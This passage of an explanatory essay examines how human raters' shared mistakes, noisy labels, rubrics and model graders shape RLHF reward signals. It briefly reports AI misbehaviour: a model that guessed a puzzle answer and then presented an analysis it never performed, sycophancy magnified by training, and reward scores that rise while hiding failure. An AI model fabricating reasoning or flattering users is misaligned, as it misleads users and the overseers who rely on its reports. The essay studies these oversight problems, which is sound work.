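In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, pooling an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five raters whose mistakes were independent would have reached about 90%. An appendix gives the majority's accuracy in the same round as 84.7%, which is still well below that. In a later round, practised raters scored 82.7% individually and 85.8% by majority, with an average of 3.6 ratings per sentence. Even three raters of that accuracy would have reached 92% if their mistakes had been independent.

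Part of the shortfall may come from some sentences being harder than others, and from the study counting tied votes as "Inaccurate". The study also pooled judgments to make the answer key, using the majority verdict of three raters per sentence from a separate group trained in fact-checking. The researchers reviewed some of these verdicts and found them very accurate, but a mistake that the trained raters shared would have gone into the key.

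Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators seem to have shared even more of their mistakes. Two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, against 0.49 between a verdict and the truth. If correct and incorrect programs were equally common, and people misjudged both equally often, the correlation between two people's mistakes was

$$\gamma = \frac{0.63 - 0.49^2}{1 - 0.49^2} \approx 0.51$$

*Odds Law* gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* correlated voters is worth, judged by how much the vote varies:

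$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.51, five evaluators are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above two. This is a rough estimate from a small group of students, but it suggests that hiring more people of the same kind would have helped little.

Replacing people with a panel of models doesn't necessarily help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined the verdicts of nine AI judges, each about 68% accurate. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% predicted for independent judges. Differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of that gap, so the judges must have had other weaknesses in common. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

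OpenAI's audit of "flawless" answers is the most relevant result for production raters. It suggests that a second rater may miss the same errors as the first, so pooling ratings looks like a good way to correct slips but is doubtful for subtle mistakes.

### When each comparison gets one rating

Developers don't always collect several votes on the same comparison, but a reward model can still partly pool raters' judgments because it learns from many similar comparisons.

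Suppose the training data contain thousands of pairs like the /safedir functions, with one rating each, and raters pick the secure function in a share *p* of them. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, the reward model fits the data best when the secure answer's lead in score is

$$r(B) - r(A) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The secure answer scores 0.41 points higher than the other answer if raters are right 60% of the time, and 0.41 points lower if they are right 40% of the time. The language model then trains to raise its score, so with enough training it may write the higher-scoring kind of function nearly every time. The model could therefore end up almost always right with the 60% raters and almost always wrong with the 40% raters.

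Random mistakes shrink the better answer's lead in reward without reversing it. If raters would choose the secure answer 80% of the time, but 30% of their clicks are randomly reversed, it is recorded as their choice 62% of the time. Its lead falls from 1.39 points to 0.49. The reward model still scores the secure answer higher, but a difference in length or tone can now outweigh that lead more easily.

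*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested how well reward models learn from wrong labels by reversing 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. The paper describes performance as "unaffected" until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. That is too generous, because a reward model that was 70% accurate and kept 79% of that would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

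More data may compensate for random errors. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The trend the researchers were studying kept the same shape, though the fit was a little looser, and they suspect that more samples are needed to average out the noise.

Wrong labels can also damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels in Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger.

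Wu then used the corrupted versions of the smaller model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were wrong, the picks were no better than random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. This was expected, since such labels contain no information. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer could not have detected the failure from those scores.

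It also mattered which labels were wrong. In Wu's test, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing them on the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. A rater who guesses between two close answers will still be right about half the time, but in this test all the close pairs had the wrong label, as might happen if all raters fell for the same misleading feature. The errors were artificial, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in production, but developers should expect more close pairs as their models improve.

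Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose the problem. In another part of the study, 50 people on Prolific chose between AI answers and then justified their choices. Sometimes the page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The experimenter caused these errors, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how often people choose badly. But the results suggest that a sensible written explanation is weak evidence of a considered choice.

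Flattery is a plausible example of a shared preference that training magnifies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which the direction that training shifts a model's endorsement of users' views depends on whether endorsing answers tend to earn higher scores from the reward model. If they do, training increases endorsement. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls earlier evidence for this process mostly observational, because researchers often couldn't separate the effects of the reward model and the training algorithm. It is therefore uncertain how much of the flattery in released models comes from their raters.

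### Students that outperform their teachers

A strong model might have knowledge that its raters lack. If it can already distinguish secure code from insecure code, the ratings only have to indicate that the developer wants secure code. Raters may manage that even if they misjudge many individual cases.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a weaker rater can give a useful training signal, using a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do.

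They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one experiment, a stronger image model was trained on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier that was 56.6% accurate. The stronger model reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when it was trained on correct labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, which is a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 42%. A PGR of zero would mean that it did no better than AlexNet.

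| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, with GPT-4 learning from a model at the level of GPT-2 | Typically about half |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% with teachers closer to the student |
| Predicting the preferences in ChatGPT's rating data | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues raised the share to nearly 80% by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. This shows that a strong model can learn a task well from a teacher that is often wrong.

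The result for ChatGPT's data is the most relevant to RLHF, and it is much weaker than the results for the language tasks. The result improved by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first trained on the text of the conversations without seeing the ratings. It reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment. But they used the correct labels to find that moment, and a developer whose raters can't judge the answers wouldn't have those labels. Burns and colleagues left open why reward modelling was so much harder.

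The experiment doesn't test whether a model can overcome production raters' mistakes, even though it used their ratings, because it counted their choices as correct. The mistakes the student learned from were made by a small model trying to predict those choices. If every rater preferred the insecure /safedir function, a student that chose the secure one would be marked wrong. The low figure shows how poorly a student learned human preferences from the small model's poor predictions of them. It could underestimate or overestimate how much a strong model learns from people who misjudge its code.

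### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. One is that language models learn from so much human writing that they become very good at predicting what people will say. A student trained on human ratings could therefore predict the rater's verdict, mistakes included, instead of using its own knowledge. The teachers in the experiments were small models, whose mistakes are less familiar to the student. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes than smaller students did, but this may not hold when the teacher is a person.

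In an extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to each question, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", so copying the teacher took no skill. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero, and even with the confidence method it fell from about 80% to 5%.

They also compared different kinds of error while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. When the wrong labels were random, the student became much more accurate than its teacher. When the errors followed a pattern that the student could reproduce exactly, it improved very little. Students were especially quick to learn errors that affected the longest questions. The programming evaluators' reliance on simple tests is also a pattern that a student could reproduce.

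The other reason is that the large models had probably seen similar questions, with human answers, during their earlier training. Weak labels may be less effective at drawing out knowledge that people haven't written down. The image experiment somewhat reduces this concern, because the stronger model had never trained on labelled pictures before it learned from AlexNet's labels.

A developer could avoid some bad labels by using only the comparisons that raters can judge reliably, but the model may not get better at harder ones. Burns and colleagues tested a similar approach by training models on easy examples with correct labels. Large models trained this way often did well on language tasks. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved average performance, but performance on the hardest puzzles stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

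*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the limits on what a student can learn from a weaker teacher come mainly from the teacher and the training objective. The teacher needs to be reasonably accurate on new examples, and its confidence should match its accuracy. Too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. This agrees with the earlier results on ChatGPT's data, where a student much stronger than its teacher often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the examples once.

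*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models that are trained on a weaker model's preferences and then tested on a different kind of preference. The weak model is also trained on trusted labels first, so the study again tests the effect of a small model's mistakes instead of a rater's. A more direct test would be to have production raters label answers whose correctness the developer can verify independently, then check whether a model trained on those labels repeats the raters' mistakes.

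### Help from an assistant

A developer can also try to prevent the mistakes by giving raters help from a model. OpenAI did this for code review, and Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help with fact-checking. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters with some of these forms of help, on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about.

| What the assistant showed | Raters' accuracy |
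|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two full cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% |

Only the search results with quotations made a statistically significant difference. Raters relied too much on the assistant's full reasoning and verdicts, and on an overall verdict shown with only a confidence score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns of an extreme version in which a rater, "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation, always defers to the assistant, so the human rating only repeats the assistant's judgment.

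Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they reached 80% accuracy. Without the assistant's help, these raters did somewhat better on sentences that the assistant got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without a bonus). But those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much, possibly because they thought that agreeing with the assistant was the best way to earn the bonus.

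Overall accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the model judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest using search results and quotations. It was 89.3% when the people had no help. This approach works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people do better than the model where its confidence is low.

That gain may be hard to repeat. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, and many of the assisted raters had probably taken part before. In a later round, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with assisted ones, so practice may explain some of the earlier improvement. The answers also came from Google's chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024, and the assistant used Gemini 1.5 Pro. People might outperform a newer model on fewer sentences.

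All the forms of help made raters slower. If a vendor introduced an assistant without raising its average estimated times, raters would have a reason to skip the quotations, or to accept a verdict if the screen showed one. The participants in this study were under less time pressure, because the researchers paid them by the hour and encouraged them to spend more time on fewer sentences.

Specially trained raters wrote the complete fact-checks that the assistant learned to imitate. They used the same search tool as the assistant and followed the same five steps, from splitting a sentence into claims to giving a final verdict. Software rejected any fact-check whose quotations didn't match the search results word for word. The finished model was more accurate than the typical person from Prolific, so a small group of well-prepared people can sometimes provide a better training signal than a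 larger group of less prepared ones.

Newer trials on other tasks have also found over-reliance, as with the Prolific committees whose accuracy fell when they saw Sonnet's answers. The test closest to production is still OpenAI's code review, where CriticGPT's help made contractors more thorough but also led them to report more problems that didn't exist.

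## How much of current training depends on human ratings?

Developers can train on rewards from sources other than human raters instead of helping raters judge better. Large developers now do this widely, but they still pay people to rate outputs, and they disclose little about how much each source contributes.

### What people still rate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists three jobs for workers hired through data platforms: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Preference selection appears to be the usual RLHF task of comparing responses. The other two jobs may be used only to measure the model, not to train it.

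Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text used to train Opus 5. Some of that data may come from models, because the summary also lists synthetic data, and some may come from users who pressed a feedback button. Anthropic gives the total only as more than 10 trillion tokens, so readers can't tell from the summary how much of it is paid workers' choices.

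Cox writes that OpenAI's Project Lily contractors, who rate tone and helpfulness and flag obvious mistakes, are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. This could mean that OpenAI uses their scores to train a reward model or to decide which version to release.

*AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta hires contractors to read users' conversations to help fine-tune its models. Fortune (2025) calls this kind of human review common in the industry. The Outlier contractor who spoke to Nieman Lab rates chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT. She might check that a cover letter fits the job description and has the right tone, but the chats also cover maths and health.

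The EU summaries were supposed to make such practices easier to compare. Maynard, who has collected them in a dataset, found summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, but says the template limits what any summary can reveal. AIAL, which tracks these documents in *GPAI Training Transparency*, could not find summaries for models including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) had already criticized OpenAI and Google for describing the data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only very briefly.

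Even an exact percentage of training that uses human ratings could mislead, because ratings also shape training indirectly when a reward model learns from them, as one did for InstructGPT. Current training is too large for people to score every answer. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training, spread over thousands of training environments. One person spending five minutes rating each episode would need 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. People's influence therefore depends on what they contribute to the system that does the scoring.

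### From rating answers to writing the checks

Each of the main alternatives to ratings gives people a different job.

| Source of the reward | What scores each answer | What people contribute | How their mistakes reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | A reward model that predicts raters' choices | Comparisons and scores | Raters share a blind spot |
| Verifiable rewards | A program | Tests and answer keys | A test is missing or a key is wrong |
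| AI feedback | A model that applies written principles | The principles | A principle is vague or leaves something out |
| Rubrics with a model grader | A model that checks each criterion | Criteria and weights, unless a model writes those too | A criterion is missing or has the wrong weight |

A verifiable reward for the /safedir function could come from two tests, one checking that it opens an ordinary file inside /safedir and the other that it refuses one in /etc. The insecure Answer A passes both and gets the full reward. The person who writes the tests, rather than the rater, now has to think of symbolic links. This is an improvement because the tests will score thousands of answers, so a developer can justify having a security expert work on them for a day. However, a single oversight in the tests affects all of those answers.

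Automatic checks often cover only the final answer. Anthropic found that Opus 5, during training, guessed the answer to a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube because the puzzle looked familiar, then presented an analysis it had never carried out. A program that checks only the chosen letter against an answer key would reward such a response if the guess was correct, even though the analysis was invented.

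With AI feedback, a model compares two answers under a written principle, and its choice replaces a human rater's. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 as Constitutional AI. Anthropic now says it aims Opus 5's post-training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, but this doesn't show how much of the judging is done by models rather than people. A principle such as "choose the more secure program" works only if the judging model can tell which program is more secure.

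Rubrics extend automatic scoring to work that has no single right answer. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on making agents safer, describes verifiable rewards as effective for maths and code, and cites work that uses rubrics for medical and scientific reasoning and expert-curated ones for complex conversations. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give a common scoring rule. Each criterion *j* has a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, which is negative for bad behaviour, and the grader sets *v<sub>j</sub>* to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

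$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for the /safedir function gives 5 points for opening an ordinary file, 5 for refusing one in another folder and 2 for clear comments. Answer A meets all three criteria and scores 12/12, or 1, even though it follows a symbolic link out of /safedir. Answer B is secure but poorly commented and scores 10/12, or 0.83, so even a perfectly accurate grader would prefer the insecure answer. If a specialist adds a criterion worth −6 points for following the link, Answer A drops to 6/12, or 0.5, and Answer B wins.

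### How good the grader has to be

Plesner and colleagues tested how much a grader's accuracy matters once the rubric is fixed. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using different models as graders, and measured how closely each grader agreed with three leading models. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the fraction of the grader's "met" verdicts that the leading model also gave and the fraction of the leading model's "met" verdicts that the grader also gave.

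Graders with higher agreement scores did not reliably produce better models. As graders on the difficult medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score (0.76), but training with Gemma gave one of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B left models scoring lower than before training. Very weak graders could also make models worse. Training with LFM2 24B, which had an agreement score of 0.54, left the smallest model well below its starting score.

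Part of the explanation may lie in the training algorithm, which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here *r̄* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. If a grader wrongly marks every answer as meeting a criterion, all the rewards rise by the same amount and *A<sub>i</sub>* doesn't change. Mistakes do harm when they change the order of the answers or the distances between their rewards, and F1 doesn't distinguish these mistakes from harmless ones. Plesner and colleagues did not test which mistakes caused which results.

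Their experiment also shows why developers like model graders. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. But the leading models that were the standard for measuring agreement also scored the trained models, so the experiment would not reveal an error they all shared. Two people with expertise in rubrics checked 50 of Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no mistakes, but a sample that small doesn't rule out an error rate of nearly 6%. The experiment also took the rubrics as given, including those for the medical tasks, which came from OpenAI's HealthBench.

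### Google's statement and the reported automatic rater

Google gives the most explicit denial that ratings train its models. It told Engadget in December 2024 that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. In September 2025 it told the Guardian that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to a passage quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

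The plainest reading is that raters only evaluate the models, and their ratings aren't used in training. Their mistakes could still affect which version is released. If Google compared ten versions of Gemini and released the one raters liked best, a version whose flaws they tended to miss would be more likely to be chosen. This is a much weaker influence than reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises each answer.

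The word "directly" means Google's statement could be true even if ratings train a reward model, because a company could describe that influence as indirect. The statement also doesn't cover text that raters rewrite, such as the answer about bladder cancer that one of them edited. There is no public evidence that Google chose its words to hide either practice, but nobody outside the company can rule that out.

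Wired reported another possible route in September 2025. Its article, quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, says internal documents indicate that GlobalLogic "seems to be" using its raters to train a Google system that could rate responses automatically, with the aim of replacing the raters. Business Standard also hedges, writing that the documents "suggest" this. Both accounts rely on Wired's investigation, so they don't confirm each other.

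Wired's report and Google's statement could both be true. Google might use an automatic rater only to test finished models, in which case the human ratings would still only measure how well those models perform. If Google used the same rater as a grader during training, the human ratings would indirectly shape Gemini.

Either way, the system would learn from people whom GlobalLogic had told to rate only the parts of a prompt they understood. Unless Google excluded ratings with a note about missing expertise, an automatic rater would partly learn to predict how someone with an English PhD would rate an answer about petri dishes, and would apply those predictions to far more answers than that person could rate.

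### When a model writes the rubric

A developer could remove people from the process almost entirely by having a model write the rubric as well as apply it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets and kept difficult cases, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers.

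Two experienced human evaluators and Google's Gemini picked the better answer in each of 100 randomly chosen pairs, once with the experts' rubrics and once with rubrics written by Gemini.

| Who judged the pair | With human-written rubrics | With Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People using the Gemini-written rubrics were right 61% of the time, only 11 points better than guessing. People also applied the better rubrics more accurately than Gemini did.

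The model-written rubric went wrong on the prompt "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked. Another user wanted Java code to convert every possible SQL database query for use in MongoDB, a different kind of database. The experts wanted the answer to admit that this was unrealistic, but the model's rubric specified programming tools the user had never mentioned.

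When Zhang and colleagues used more computing power to sample additional model-written rubrics for each prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed around 57%. With just two human-written criteria per prompt, it reached 75.4%.

The 92% accuracy measures agreement with human preference labels, and people's rubrics may match those labels partly because the rubric writers and labellers share tastes. One of the selection rules favoured pairs on which model judges had reasoned badly, which probably made models look worse than they would on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues report no result for people working without any rubric, so we can't tell whether Gemini's criteria made the evaluators less accurate or just failed to help them. The sample is small, though a 31-point drop is too large to put down to chance.

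The rubric writers were practitioners in the relevant fields and doctoral students, mostly in computing, rather than production raters. Models newer than Gemini 3 may also write better criteria. Still, the result suggests that people may not have fallen behind models in every way. Someone who could not write a better answer than the model may be better at saying what a good answer needs.

A model judge can also pick the wrong answer when its criteria are correct. In one case, a judge marked an answer as failing the requirement for a complete piece of code, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

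### Graders that learn from ratings

Developers can also train the rubric writer or the grader, often on human preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both to reproduce recorded choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with image generation, creates several rubrics for each labelled pair and checks whether they support the original choice.

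Suppose the original raters had chosen the insecure /safedir function. A method of this kind would tend to discard a criterion about symbolic links, because it would favour the other answer, but would keep one about tidy comments. The finished rubric would look like a specialist's checklist but would miss the same security flaw the raters missed.

For some tasks, the goal is to reproduce preferences. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for emotional support conversations and rewards it for giving the most weight to the kind of support that the preferred reply offers most. If people in distress do want to be heard before they get advice, a rubric that copies this preference is working as intended.

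A developer can also calibrate a grader without human raters. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a grader on the median score that several leading models give for each criterion. If most of those models make the same mistake, the grader is trained to treat it as correct. The rubric may go unchecked too, because current methods largely assume it is right (*C2*, 2026).

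Google recommends testing model judges against expert humans and correcting for chance agreement, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Google also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Testing against experts is sound where the experts are right, but a judge that finds an error they missed will score lower for disagreeing with them.

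### Where raters' mistakes would reach the model

When code and mathematics are checked automatically, a rater who can't follow a solution does little harm to its correctness, because the reward for correctness doesn't depend on her. Her mistakes can still affect whatever the checks leave out, such as security, readability and the honesty of the explanation, if the developer uses ratings for those. Errors in expert-made tests also affect the reward, whoever rates the rest. Anthropic's documents don't include the share of Opus 5's training environments that rely on automatic checks alone. It also isn't public whether OpenAI still trains on code comparisons like those its contractors made in 2024.

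A competence gap between raters and models is most likely to affect training on open-ended expert work, such as medical advice, legal memos and research reports. No program can check a whole treatment plan, and if generalists rate it, the reward can favour a wrong dose that is stated confidently. A specialist can write a rubric for the plan instead, though the reward then covers only the dangers the specialist thought of. Rubrics should still reduce the harm, since a physician can take more care over one list of criteria than over hundreds of ratings. Developers don't disclose how often answers to expert questions are graded by a specialist's rubric, a model's rubric or a generalist's opinion, so the size of the problem in any current model is unknown.

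Ratings of style and conduct probably affect released models most directly, and OpenAI's and Meta's contractors spend at least some of their time producing them. Subject knowledge matters less for these ratings, and people may still be better than models at setting the rules. On RubricBench's safety prompts, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict about 25% of the time when it used its own rubrics and 91% of the time when it used rubrics written by people, which spelled out when to refuse.

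But judging conduct sometimes requires knowing the subject. If a user proposes a mistaken physics theory and ChatGPT agrees in a calm, friendly tone, a reviewer who doesn't know any physics will see a clear and suitably warm reply. She can recognise effusive praise in any subject, but she won't notice this kind of flattery unless she knows the user is wrong.
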